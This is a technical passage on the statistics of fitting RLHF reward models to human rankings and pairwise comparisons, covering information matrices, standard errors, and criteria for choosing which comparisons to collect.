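Developers often collect rankings but fit the reward model to pairs. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into the K(K − 1)/2 pairs it implies, which is six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Lambert explains that shuffling these pairs into the dataset as separate examples made the reward model overfit, because pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated. OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses.

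Splitting a ranking into pairs is a valid way to estimate the weights, because each pair in a Plackett–Luce ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model. But the pairs are not independent. In the running example, A beats B with probability 3/5 and C with probability 3/4. If the answers were independent, A would beat both with probability 0.45, but A comes first in a ranking with probability 0.5. Three independent answers would also form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, 20% of the time. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so some of its pairs follow from the others and add no information.

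The resulting error is easy to calculate when all rewards are equal. The split score for an option's reward is the number of other options it beats, minus the expected number. If the K − 1 comparisons were independent, this score would have variance (K − 1)/4. In a ranking, the number of options beaten is equally likely to be anything from 0 to K − 1, so the variance is (K² − 1)/12, which is (K + 1)/3 times as large. Software that treats the pairs as independent therefore understates the variance of the estimated rewards by that factor. The true standard errors are 29% larger than the reported ones for rankings of four options, and 83% larger for rankings of nine.

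Correcting the standard errors doesn't make the split fit as precise as a fit to the full ranking. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse both fits for a linear reward with fixed features. They prove that both converge to the true weights if rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, and that the full-likelihood fit has the smaller variance in large samples. Its variance is the inverse of the ranking information. The variance of the split fit has the form

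W⁻¹ Γ W⁻¹,

where W is the information that the pairs would give if they were independent and Γ is the actual covariance of the split score. With independent pairs, Γ would equal W, and the expression would reduce to W⁻¹.

The paper's printed formula for the ranking information sums over ordered pairs of options, so it counts each pair twice and needs halving. Otherwise the full fit would appear to have half the variance of the split fit even for K = 2, when the two are the same. In the paper's simulations, with three features and up to 500 rankings of four or nine options, the full fit had a smaller error than the split fit, and the gap was larger for nine options. The paper's error bounds for finite samples seem to make splitting look better, because only the bound for the full fit grows with K, but Zhu and colleagues think that this comes from a loose analysis of the full likelihood.

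With equal rewards, splitting a ranking of four options into pairs loses 6% of the information. Six independent pairs would carry 3 units, and dividing by 5/3 leaves 1.8, compared with 1.917 for the full likelihood. The loss is 12.5% for nine options and approaches 25% for very long rankings. In the running example, the determinant is 0.0819 for the split fit and 0.0889 for the full one, so splitting loses as much information as discarding about 4% of the rankings. Treating the pairs as independent would wrongly give 0.140, a value the split fit would need 31% more rankings to reach.

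OpenAI's averaging solves the overfitting problem but may give long rankings too little weight. A ranking of nine gets the same total weight as a ranking of four, although it has about three times as much information. With equal rewards, the best weight for each pair in a ranking of K items is proportional to 1/(K + 1). A pair from a ranking of nine should then count half as much as a pair from a ranking of four, but averaging makes it count a sixth as much. This calculation assumes fixed features, and training the whole network might justify stronger down-weighting. Developers can avoid the problem by using the Plackett–Luce likelihood directly, as Lambert says the Starling team did.

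A small difference in precision may not show up in the behaviour of a trained system. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained simulated robot arms on three tasks, using a vision-language model instead of people to rank three, four or five images by progress on the task. They fitted some reward models to the full rankings and others to the same kind of rankings split into pairs. The best full-ranking setup reached a mean success rate of 86%. On each task, at least one ranking length matched or beat the other methods, but this comparison favours full rankings because it counts the best of three lengths. In two of the three tasks, one of the two ways of using rankings had the highest success rate among the preference-based methods. Neither way was clearly better, which is unsurprising if splitting loses only 4% to 8% of the information at these lengths.

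Katkuri and colleagues also describe work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting rankings into pairs performed better in practice and took less computation, even though longer rankings should in theory improve the full-likelihood fit. The full likelihood's large-sample advantage is therefore a weak reason to rewrite a training pipeline that already handles the split pairs sensibly.

More informative answers also don't help with options that rarely appear in any comparison. A rarely compared option can look best by chance. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which choosing the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate removes the problem, and they note that rankings need this correction as much as pairs do.

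### Information per unit of effort

A ranking of four is worth asking for if it takes the annotator less than 3.8 times as much effort as a pair, and a best-of-four choice if it takes less than 1.5 times as much. Whether these conditions hold depends on which parts of the task take up the annotator's time.

If annotators spend nearly all their time reading, the number of responses they read is a fair measure of that time. A pair then gives 0.25 units of information per response read, a best-of-four choice 0.19, and a full ranking 0.48. The best-of-four choice gives the least because the annotator reads four responses but reports only one judgement. When responses are long, it makes sense to ask for a full ranking instead of only the best response.

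Separate pairs can be more efficient than a full ranking if deciding takes most of the time. A person who ranks four responses by comparing two at a time needs at least 4⅔ comparisons on average. The same number of separate pair answers would give 2.33 units of information, compared with 1.917 from the ranking. For items that people take in quickly, such as small images, pairs or best choices may therefore give more information for the same time. In some applications the winner is also known before the rest of the order. El Mesaoudi-Paul and colleagues describe a user who runs several algorithms on the same problem in parallel and stops them all as soon as one finishes, whereas a full ranking would require waiting for the slowest.

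Longer rankings may also be less accurate. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small K because people can hold only a limited number of items in mind, and they cite a recommendation by Saaty and Ozdemir (2003) to compare no more than seven. InstructGPT used rankings of up to nine. Katkuri and colleagues suggest that people struggle to rank every item when the differences are subtle, and that fatigue limits how long they can continue. Neither paper tests these claims on human annotators, since Zhu and colleagues simulated their answers and Katkuri and colleagues got theirs from a model.

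If people's judgements are c times as noisy when they rank as when they compare pairs, the information a ranking gives about the rewards falls by a factor of c². When reading takes most of the annotators' time, a ranking of four gives more information per unit of time than pairs do until its noise is about 1.4 times as large. A developer could check this by having the same annotators compare some responses in pairs and rank others in a small pilot, and recording how long each answer takes and how often people agree.

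### Whether the gain from long rankings is real

The figures for rankings depend more heavily on the Plackett–Luce model than those for pairs do. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use the fact that, under this model, pairs with no option in common give independent results even if they come from the same ranking. A ranking of K options therefore contains K/2 independent pair answers (rounded down), and a learning algorithm that needs many answers about the same pair can get them from fewer questions by including several copies of each option. They caution that the gain "might be an artifact of the PL model", because a person is unlikely to judge each copy of A against a copy of B independently.

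The model can overstate the information in a ranking that contains duplicates. Suppose A and B have equal rewards and a developer shows two copies of each. Under the model, a ranking of the four gives 0.64 units of information about the difference between A and B, about 2.6 times the 0.25 from a single pair. But an annotator who notices the copies would decide between A and B only once, so the ranking would give no more information than one pair.

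Identical copies are an extreme case. When the four responses clearly differ, more of the noise may be specific to each response. But an annotator who misreads the prompt, or who cares unusually little about accuracy, will carry the same error through the ranking. The same person would also carry it through six separate pairs, so the figure of 3 units for six pairs holds only if the judgements are independent, ideally made by different people.

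Wang and colleagues leave developing a better model for rankings as an open problem. This affects methods for choosing which rankings to collect. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024), for example, bases its method on Plackett–Luce information. If the model overstates the information in a long ranking, such a method will request too few answers to reach the predicted precision.

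An advantage of splitting rankings into pairs is that it allows a partial remedy after the rankings are collected. A developer can fit the split pairs and estimate Γ from the observed variation in split scores across rankings, instead of from the Plackett–Luce formula. The standard errors are then valid in large samples even if the pairs within a ranking are more correlated than the model implies, provided that each pair still follows the Bradley–Terry model and different rankings are independent.

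## Adding up the answers and reading off the error of the reward estimate

A single answer to "A, B or C?" leaves both weights very uncertain. When many people answer independently, the information in their answers adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. A developer with a rough idea of the choice probabilities can therefore predict standard errors before collecting any answers. The prediction can be badly wrong when there are few answers for each weight. Some differences in reward also stay unknown no matter how many people answer.

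### From total information to standard errors

The log-likelihood of independent answers is the sum of their separate log-likelihoods, so the total score s is the sum of the separate scores. Each score has mean zero at the true weights, and the covariance matrices of independent variables add. If the developer asks comparisons with option sets S₁, …, S_N, the total information is

M = I(S₁) + I(S₂) + … + I(S_N).

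The sum can mix pairs, best choices and rankings, each with its own matrix.

At the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ the total score is zero. Moving from the true θ to θ̂ changes the score by about −M(θ̂ − θ), because M is minus the mean Hessian. So

θ̂ − θ ≈ M⁻¹s.

The covariance of s is M, so the covariance of the estimate is about M⁻¹MM⁻¹ = M⁻¹. This step requires the choice model to be correct, since otherwise the covariance of s differs from M.

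In the running example, N best-of-three answers give N times the matrix with rows (1/4, −1/6) and (−1/6, 2/9). Its inverse has rows (8/N, 6/N) and (6/N, 9/N). The variances of the two estimated weights are 8/N and 9/N, so with 100 answers the standard errors are 0.28 for correctness and 0.30 for politeness. The true weights are 1.10 and 0.69, so 100 answers show fairly clearly that people value correctness, but leave a lot of doubt about how much.

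A direct calculation gives the same variances. The estimated weight for correctness is the logarithm of the ratio of the number of people who chose A to the number who chose C. The variance of this log ratio is about 1/(Np_A) + 1/(Np_C), which is (2 + 6)/N = 8/N.

The variance of an estimated reward difference is zᵀM⁻¹z. For A and B, this is (8 + 9 − 2 × 6)/N = 5/N, which is less than the variance of either weight. Few people choose C, so C's reward is the least certain of the three, and an error in it shifts both weights in the same direction. This error cancels when the developer compares A with B.

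The same calculation shows how the standard errors change when the developer spends 100 answers differently:

| 100 answers | Correctness (A − C) | Politeness (B − C) | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All best-of-three | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Half best-of-three, half "B or C?" | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Half "A or C?", half "B or C?" | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Replacing half of the three-way questions with "B or C?" makes the politeness weight more precise and the correctness weight less precise.

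### The Cramér–Rao bound

The *Cramér–Rao bound* also involves M⁻¹. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) states it for pairwise choices with a linear reward. If an estimator is unbiased at the true weights and to first order around them, the variance of every reward difference it estimates is at least zᵀM⁻¹z.

This is a lower limit, and there may be no estimator that comes close to it. It also doesn't apply to biased estimators. For example, a program that ignored the answers and always returned the weights (1, 1) would have zero variance. The maximum likelihood estimate, which developers actually use, is slightly biased and can be infinite, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it either.

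Li and Xu also prove a lower bound on the error that holds even for biased estimators. They consider the worst case over all weights that keep the reward differences in the comparisons within a fixed range. Once there are enough answers, any estimator's worst-case squared error is at least a constant times the trace of the inverse of a matrix closely related to M. A better estimator therefore can't make up for a poor choice of comparisons unless the developer knows something more about the weights.

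### Differences that no number of answers can determine

If vᵀx is the same for all the options in each comparison, changing the weights along v leaves every choice probability unchanged. Then vᵀMv = 0, so M has no inverse, and more answers to the same questions can't give it one. This happens, for example, when every question asks about the same two options, A and B.

When each item has its own reward, adding a constant to all the rewards always has this effect. *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) removes the ambiguity by fixing one item's reward at zero. Zhu and colleagues instead require the weights to sum to zero. That works when each item has its own weight, but with shared features it can exclude the true weights. In the running example, it would force the weight on politeness to be the negative of the weight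 on correctness.

If people only compare responses to the same prompt, the unknown constant can differ between prompts. A reward model might give 2.1 to a response about cooking and 1.3 to a response about tax, but the comparisons alone don't show that the first is better. The gap between prompts comes from the penalty, the starting point of training or an assumption built into the features. The gap does no harm when developers train a policy with the penalized objective described earlier, because the best policy for each prompt stays the same, but it matters if they use one score threshold to filter responses to many prompts. Zhu and colleagues remark that their results extend to comparisons of responses to different prompts. Such comparisons could help determine the gaps.

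If each item has its own separate reward, a chain of comparisons has to link every item to every other. Shared features can make up for missing links. In Li and Xu's example with four options, people compare (0, 0) with (1, 1) and (0, 1) with (1, 0), so no comparison links the two pairs. But the feature differences, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), point in different directions, so the answers determine both weights and therefore the rewards of all four options. This works only if the reward is linear in the features, which can't be checked here by comparing options across the two pairs.

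### Comparisons as a network of resistors

When each item has its own reward, M has a form that engineers use for electrical circuits. Suppose that n_ij people compare items i and j, and that p_ij is the probability that i wins. The pair has weight

c_ij = n_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij).

For i ≠ j, the entry of M in row i and column j is −c_ij, and each diagonal entry is the sum of the weights of all pairs that include that item. M is therefore a *weighted graph Laplacian*. If each pair is a wire with conductance c_ij, the variance of the estimated reward difference between two items is the *effective resistance* between them, which is the resistance a meter would measure if connected to those two points.

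The same picture covers best-of-K choices, where each answer adds a wire of conductance p_q p_l between every two options q and l in the set. In the running example, one best-of-three answer gives resistances of 6 between A and B, 12 between A and C, and 18 between B and C. Current can flow from A to C directly, with resistance 12, or through B, with resistance 6 + 18 = 24. In parallel, these paths have resistance 1/(1/12 + 1/24) = 8, which is the variance found earlier.

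The circuit also shows how much the choice of pairs can affect the variance. Suppose that four items have equal rewards and the developer collects 30 pair labels. If people compare only 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 4, each link in this chain gets 10 labels and has variance 1/(10 × 1/4) = 0.4. Resistances in series add, so the variance between the two ends is 1.2. Kahle and colleagues add inverse weights along a chain in this way in their proofs. If people instead compare all six pairs five times each, the variance between any two items is 0.4, which is the same as the chain gives for neighbouring items and a third of what it gives for the two ends.

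When the rewards are far apart, however, the chain gives the more precise estimate. If each item's reward exceeds the previous one's by 2, direct comparisons of distant items are so predictable that they add little information. The variance of the estimated difference between the end items is then 2.9 for the chain and 3.8 for all six pairs.

### When there is no finite estimate

The maximum likelihood estimate can fail to exist even when M has an inverse. If some change in the weights never lowers the chosen option's lead over a rejected option in any answer, and raises at least one lead, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights move further in that direction. Statisticians call this *separation*. When each item has its own reward, a finite estimate exists only if, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group was chosen over an item in the other.

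The usual remedy, regularization, subtracts a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood, which adds λ times the identity to M. Li and Xu warn that when the answers are separated, the size of the estimate in the affected direction depends mainly on the penalty. If ten people compare A with C and all choose A, which happens 5.6% of the time, the estimated weight on correctness is 1.63 for λ = 1, 3.36 for λ = 0.1 and 5.25 for λ = 0.01.

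The penalty biases the estimates even when the data are not separated. With 100 best-of-three answers and λ = 1, the estimates of both weights are about 0.11 too low on average, while their standard errors fall from 0.28 to 0.25 and from 0.30 to 0.27. The mean squared error falls for both weights, to slightly below the Cramér–Rao bound for unbiased estimators. Some bias can therefore be worth accepting, but a standard error that doesn't account for it will understate the error of the estimate.

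*Firth's correction*, which depends less on an arbitrary λ, adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. In the running example this determinant is proportional to p_A p_B p_C, so the correction is the same as adding half an answer to each option's count. If ten people split 6, 4 and 0, the estimate becomes (ln(6.5/0.5), ln(4.5/0.5)), or (2.56, 2.20). Both values are finite, though far too high.

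### How many answers the approximation needs

Li and Xu simulated pairwise answers for a reward with 50 weights and compared the error of the estimate with the Cramér–Rao bound. With up to about 150 answers, most simulated data sets had no finite estimate. Nearly all of them had one by about 350 answers, but the typical error came close to the bound only from about 1,650 answers. Between about 350 and 1,650 answers, standard errors from M⁻¹ would have been too small, even though the software's output looked normal.

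They found a similar gap in simulations of a 24-weight model based on a survey in which university employees chose between flights. By 192 answers, the estimates were almost certain to be finite, but their error was still well above the bound. Firth's correction was more stable, and its error nearly reached the bound at 576 answers. Li and Xu therefore recommend it as the more reliable default for problems of this kind, although they know of no finite-sample guarantee for it with many weights.

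Part of the excess error is bias, which shrinks as 1/N, while the standard error shrinks as 1/√N. With two weights, the bias soon becomes negligible. In the running example, the bias in the correctness weight is about 0.02 after 100 answers, compared with a standard error of 0.28. Bias matters much more when there are many weights.

In Li and Xu's theory, the number of answers sufficient to ensure a finite estimate grows with d^(3/2), where d is the number of weights. The number sufficient to bring the error near its theoretical minimum grows with between d^(3/2) and d². For the 768 weights in the last layer of a small reward model, these powers are about 21,000 and 590,000. They show only how the requirement grows, because the theorems leave out constants and include a factor of B³, where log B is the largest reward difference in the comparisons. B³ was about 8,100 in the flight simulations,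 so the theory is probably very pessimistic. Still, 2,000 pair labels for 768 weights is fewer than three answers per weight, and at that ratio most of Li and Xu's simulations had no finite estimate. With so few labels per weight, M⁻¹ may help a developer compare possible designs, but it shouldn't be trusted as an error bar.

### Testing a finite-sample guarantee

Schacht and colleagues offer a guarantee that doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation. For a fit with penalty λ, they state that

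E[(θ̂ − θ)(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ] ≤ (1 − r)⁻⁴ M⁻¹,

where M includes the λ term. The inequality means that the mean squared error of any weighted sum of the estimates is at most (1 − r)⁻⁴ times the value that M⁻¹ gives. The factor is 1.5 for r = 0.1 and 16 for r = 0.5. If the bound held, it would be a strong reason to choose comparisons that make M large. But its assumptions are hard to meet, and the proof has two errors.

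One assumption is that ‖θ‖² is at most 1/λ, which limits the bias from the penalty. The running example has ‖θ‖² = 1.69, so λ can be at most 0.59. In the paper's simulations with known weights, λ is 100 and ‖θ‖² is 1, which is a hundred times the limit of 0.01.

The other assumption is that, for every possible set of answers, the error satisfies

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀM₀(θ̂ − θ) ≤ r², with r < 1,

where M₀ is the total information without the λ term. Schacht and colleagues expect this to hold with high probability when there are enough answers. But M₀ grows as fast as the squared error shrinks. Without a penalty, the left side approaches a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is d. With two weights it is below 1 in only 39% of large samples, no matter how large, and with 768 weights practically never. A penalty strong enough to outweigh the answers could make the condition hold,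 but then the estimate would reflect mostly the penalty.

The proof must also bound how far the information can fall between θ and θ̂. It does this with *self-concordance*, a condition on how fast a function's curvature changes. The standard version requires |f‴| ≤ 2(f″)^(3/2). For one pairwise answer, the loss f, as a function of the reward difference, has f″ = p(1 − p) and |f‴| = p(1 − p)|1 − 2p|. The condition reduces to p(1 − p) ≥ 1/8, which fails when p is below about 0.15 or above about 0.85.

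The inequality that the proof takes from self-concordance can also fail. Suppose the favourite in a pair wins 95% of the time, and the reward difference grows by 3. The inequality then requires p(1 − p) to be at least 0.0057, but it is actually 0.0026. Collecting many answers about the same reward difference widens the range of p in which the condition holds, but never to all values.

Li and Xu use a weaker property, in the form |f‴| ≤ f″, from Francis Bach's 2010 work on logistic regression. It holds for every p because |1 − 2p| is never more than 1. It implies that p(1 − p) falls by a factor of at most e^D when the reward difference changes by D. In the 95% example, it correctly guarantees that p(1 − p) is at least 0.0024. If D is the largest error in the reward difference between any two options that people compared, the information at θ̂ is at least e^(−D) times the information at θ.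 Using this bound in the proof replaces (1 − r)⁻⁴ with e^(2D), which is 1.2 for D = 0.1 and 2.7 for D = 0.5. Unlike r, D shrinks as answers accumulate, provided the comparisons continue to cover the same differences.

A second problem remains, because the proof effectively squares a matrix inequality, and this isn't valid in general. Without that step, and with the corrected factor, the argument shows only that

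E[(θ̂ − θ)ᵀM(θ̂ − θ)] ≤ e^(2D) d.

This limits the total weighted error across all directions. It also implies a bound on the error in each direction, but with an extra factor of d, which is 768 for the small reward model.

Other finite-sample results also bound a total error of this kind. Zhu and colleagues restrict the weights to a bounded set and show that the squared error, weighted by the average of zzᵀ, is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/N with probability 1 − δ. Directions that no comparison covers don't count towards this error. Li and Xu drop the restriction and obtain a similar rate, with extra factors of B and log d. Their bound holds with high probability rather than on average, because the estimate may be infinite without a penalty.

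### Choosing comparisons in the light of earlier answers

The calculations so far assume that the developer chose all the comparisons in advance. If earlier answers influence which comparisons come next, the likelihood has the same form, and each new score still has mean zero given the earlier answers. But M then depends on the answers, so M⁻¹ is no longer a reliable approximation to the covariance unless M, suitably scaled, approaches a fixed matrix as the data accumulate.

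The estimates can also become more biased. Suppose that A and C have equal rewards. A developer asks "A or C?" twice, stops if C wins both times, and otherwise asks twice more. A's share of the wins then averages 44% instead of 50%, because the developer stops after an unlucky start for A and never collects the answers that might correct it.

Education researchers have run into this problem in comparative judgement, where teachers mark essays by comparing them in pairs. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) point out that adaptive pairing can bias the estimates, and they cite a warning that it also inflates the reliability scores examiners use to judge a ranking. They claim a convergence guarantee for their own adaptive method, which relies on choosing some of the pairs at random. Such a guarantee describes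 what happens as the number of answers grows without limit, so the standard errors may still be wrong after a few hundred. A developer who needs dependable standard errors can set aside part of the budget for comparisons chosen in advance, and calculate the estimate and its error from those answers alone.

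## Scoring a candidate comparison

Suppose a developer has asked "A or C?" 40 times and "B or C?" five times, and can afford one more answer. At the true weights of the running example, the total information so far is

M = diag(7.5, 1.111),

so the variance of the correctness weight is 1/7.5 = 0.133 and that of the politeness weight is 0.9. Asking "A or C?" again would reduce the first variance to 0.130 and leave the second at 0.9. Asking "B or C?" again would leave the first at 0.133 and reduce the second to 0.75. Neither question is better for both weights.

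The same problem comes up with almost any two candidates. If their feature differences point in different directions, each gives more information than the other about some combination of the weights. To rank the candidates, the developer has to reduce M to a single number, called a *criterion*, and the choice of criterion determines which errors count most.

### Five criteria

Statisticians label the common criteria with letters:

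| Criterion | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| D | maximize det M | overall uncertainty about the weights |
| A | minimize the trace of M⁻¹ | summed variance of the weights |
| V | minimize the sum of cᵀM⁻¹c over chosen predictions | summed variance of those predictions |
| G | minimize the largest cᵀM⁻¹c | variance of the least certain prediction |
| E | maximize the smallest eigenvalue of M | variance of the least certain combination vᵀθ with ‖v‖ = 1 |

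Here c is the gradient of a prediction with respect to θ. If the prediction is a reward difference, c is the feature difference z. If it is the probability of choosing option q, c is p_q(x_q − x̄).

The weights that fit the answers reasonably well form an ellipsoid around the estimate, with volume proportional to 1/√(det M). The D-criterion maximizes det M, which makes this ellipsoid as small as possible. *Construction of Heterogeneous Conjoint Choice Designs* describes it as the main criterion for designing surveys in which consumers choose between products. The criterion suits a developer who wants a good estimate of θ as a whole and has no particular prediction in mind.

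Another advantage of the D-criterion is that its ranking of designs doesn't depend on the units of the features. If the developer records politeness on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the determinant becomes 100 times as large for every design, so the ranking stays the same. This holds for any invertible linear recoding of the features. It is useful for reward models because the outputs of a network's last layer have no natural units. If M includes a penalty term, however, the developer has to recode the penalty as well.

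The A- and E-criteria depend on the units. The A-criterion makes sense when each weight is meaningful on its own and the units are comparable, for example when a researcher wants to report how much people value each feature of a car. The E-criterion protects against leaving one direction almost undetermined, but improvements in any other direction do not raise the score.

The V- and G-criteria suit a developer who knows which predictions the reward model will have to make. V is appropriate if the average error matters, and G if a single large error would do serious harm. Recoding the features does not affect either criterion if the predictions stay the same, because the changes to c and M cancel in cᵀM⁻¹c. Kessels (2006), in *Optimal Designs for the Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, says that both criteria depend on the coding, as A does. The coding can matter when the researcher averages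 over a range of possible weights, as Kessels does, and keeps the same numerical range after recoding.

The criteria often favour similar designs. Kessels computed optimal designs under the D-, A-, G- and V-criteria for surveys with 24 product descriptions, arranged in pairs or in sets of three. The D-optimal designs were 94% to 98% as efficient as the best possible design under the A- and V-criteria. Under the G-criterion, they reached 94% with pairs but only 81% with sets of three. In simulations with 50 different sets of true weights, the V-optimal design had the smallest prediction error in 60% of cases with pairs and 54% with sets of three, but the differences in error were small.

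Kessels recommends the D-criterion mainly because it is faster to compute. One run of the search took five minutes for D, but two and a half hours for V with pairs and 11 hours with sets of three. This argument is weaker when the predictions are fixed and the developer has one estimate of θ, because the developer can then add up the matrices ccᵀ once, call the sum C, and compute the V-criterion as the trace of M⁻¹C. That takes little more computation than the A-criterion. The shortcut doesn't work for G, which uses the largest variance instead of the sum.

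### The gain from one more answer

Under the D-criterion, the value of one more answer to a comparison with option set S is

log det(M + I(S)) − log det M.

The logarithm turns the factor by which the determinant grows into a gain, and the gains from successive answers then add up.

For a pair, the information matrix is w zzᵀ with w = p(1 − p). Taking M out of the determinant gives

det(M + w zzᵀ) = det M · det(I + w M⁻¹zzᵀ),

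where I is now the identity matrix. Multiplying the vector M⁻¹z by w M⁻¹zzᵀ gives the same vector back, scaled by w zᵀM⁻¹z. This is the only eigenvalue that can differ from zero, because zzᵀ has rank one. The second determinant is therefore 1 + w zᵀM⁻¹z, and the gain is

log(1 + p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z).

The first factor, p(1 − p), is the variance of the answer, so it measures how uncertain the developer is about what the person will say. The second, zᵀM⁻¹z, is the current variance of the estimated reward difference, which is large when earlier answers have revealed little about the direction z. A good question needs both factors to be large. Even if p is near 1/2, the answer adds little when earlier answers have already determined the difference precisely.

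When only one question has covered a direction so far and it has n answers, the formula gives a factor of 1 + 1/n for the next answer's effect on the determinant, whatever the probabilities. The 41st answer to "A or C?" therefore multiplies the determinant by 41/40 = 1.025, and the sixth answer to "B or C?" multiplies it by 6/5 = 1.2.

For best-of-K questions, the developer can write I(S) as UUᵀ, where U has one column √p_q (x_q − x̄) for each option. *Gone Fishing* (2021), which uses Fisher information to choose training examples for neural networks, gives the identity

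det(M + UUᵀ) = det M · det(I + UᵀM⁻¹U).

The last determinant has only K rows, so scoring a choice among four responses requires a 4 × 4 determinant even if the reward model has thousands of weights.

Shen and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the D-criterion to the alternatives. The developer doesn't have to specify which predictions matter, as G requires, or invert the information matrix, as A requires. The second reason doesn't apply to choosing questions one at a time, since the gain formula uses M⁻¹. In any case, the inverse is cheap to update after each pair:

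(M + w zzᵀ)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − w M⁻¹zzᵀM⁻¹ / (1 + w zᵀM⁻¹z).

By the Sherman–Morrison formula, one more answer to a pair with feature difference z reduces the variance of a prediction with gradient c by w(cᵀM⁻¹z)² / (1 + w zᵀM⁻¹z). For the A-criterion, the developer adds up these reductions over the individual weights.

### The gain as a reduction in entropy

Half the D-gain is also approximately the expected fall in entropy from asking the question, where the *entropy* of a probability distribution measures how uncertain its outcome is. This holds if the developer's remaining uncertainty about θ is roughly a normal distribution with covariance M⁻¹, because its entropy is then a constant minus half of log det M. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) connects several methods for choosing data in this way. It also derives a simpler upper bound that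 replaces log det(I + M⁻¹I(S)) with the trace of M⁻¹I(S). For a pair, the bound replaces log(1 + u) with u, where u is p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z.

The trace and the logarithm are close when u is small. For one more answer to "A or B?", u is 0.248 and the logarithm is 0.222. The trace is a poor measure of the value of many answers because it scores the tenth answer to a question the same as the first. Ten answers to "A or B?" would score 2.48 with the trace but only 1.25 with the logarithm.

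The determinant formula can also greatly overestimate the expected reduction in entropy when there are few answers. An answer to a two-way question can't reduce entropy by more than ln 2, or 0.69, on average. Suppose nobody has answered yet, M consists only of a penalty of λ = 0.01 on each weight, and the current estimate of both weights is zero. For the question "A or C?", half the gain is then ½ ln 26, or 1.63, more than twice the maximum, because the normal approximation is too crude in this case. The scores may still rank the candidates sensibly, but they don't measure how much the developer will learn from the answer.

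### Choosing the 46th question

After the first 45 answers, the developer can ask about any of the three pairs or show all three options. Suppose a fourth reply, D = (1, 0.1), is also available, as correct as A and slightly more polite. The table gives the value of each criterion after one more answer. The V- and G-columns use the three reward differences between A, B and C as the predictions. The E-column gives the largest variance of any unit-length combination of the weights, so lower is better there, as it is in every other column except the first.

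| Next question | D: determinant multiplied by | A | V | G | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.033 | 2.067 | 1.033 | 0.900 |
| A or B | 1.248 | 0.874 | 1.702 | 0.828 | 0.745 |
| A, B or C | 1.237 | 0.881 | 1.730 | 0.849 | 0.752 |
| B or C | 1.200 | 0.883 | 1.767 | 0.883 | 0.750 |
| A or C | 1.025 | 1.030 | 2.060 | 1.030 | 0.900 |
| A or D | 1.002 | 1.031 | 2.063 | 1.031 | 0.898 |

"A or B?" ranks first under all five criteria, although the developer has never asked it before. The reward difference between A and B has a variance of 1.033, the highest of the four pairs, and the answer is fairly hard to predict, since A wins 60% of the time. A and D are almost evenly matched, with D winning 52% of the time, but they differ only by a tenth of a unit of politeness. The variance of their reward difference is 0.009, so the answer would provide almost no information.

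In this case, adding C to "A or B?" makes the answer slightly less useful. The three-way question gives the difference between A and B a weight of 1/6, compared with 0.24 when the developer asks about that pair alone. It also provides some information about C, but much of that is about the difference between A and C, which the developer already knows well.

The A-criterion ranks the five candidates in the same order as the D-criterion, with "A, B or C?" only just ahead of "B or C?". But the A-criterion's order depends on the units. If the developer records politeness from 0 to 10, the variance of its weight shrinks by a factor of 100, and the summed variance reflects mostly the correctness weight. "A, B or C?" then comes first with a summed variance of 0.1369, followed by "A or B?" with 0.1374 and "A or C?" with 0.1391, while "B or C?" drops to fourth with 0.1408. The change of units does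 not affect the D-criterion's factors.

The V-criterion can also select a different question if the developer wants to make different predictions. Suppose the aim is to predict how much people prefer a correct and polite reply over C. This reward difference is the sum of the two weights. Its variance would be 0.883 after "B or C?", 0.914 after the three-way question and 0.920 after "A or B?", so "B or C?" is the best choice. An answer to "A or B?" makes the estimate of the difference between the weights more precise, but it leaves their errors positively correlated, so the sum is less certain than after "B or C?".

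In the softmax model, asking people to compare one of two options with a third can improve the estimate of the difference between the two more than asking about them directly, because some answers are more informative than others. In the example, one more answer to "B or C?" reduces the variance of the estimated difference between B and C from 0.900 to 0.750, while an answer to "A or B?" reduces it to 0.744. The answer to "A or B?" is less predictable, and the developer already knows A's position relative to C well enough to use A as a reference point. If every answer had the same weight, "B or C?" would be slightly better. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) gives every answer the same weight and proves a related result for items with separate scores. If a chain of earlier comparisons connects every two items, and people haven't yet compared items i and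 j, then asking about i and j reduces the variance of their estimated difference more than asking about any other new pair.

### Rules that use only part of the formula

Developers sometimes use simpler scoring rules that drop or replace one of the two factors in the gain. These rules can differ sharply from the D-criterion when the candidates include very similar or very different options. For example, suppose the first feature counts correct statements, and a fifth reply, F = (5, 0), contains five.

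| Pair | Entropy of the answer | Predicted reward gap | Determinant without probabilities multiplied by | det M multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.673 | 0.41 | 1.225 | 1.248 |
| B or C | 0.637 | 0.69 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| A or C | 0.562 | 1.10 | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| A or D | 0.693 | 0.07 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| F or B | 0.047 | 4.80 | 1.825 | 1.034 |
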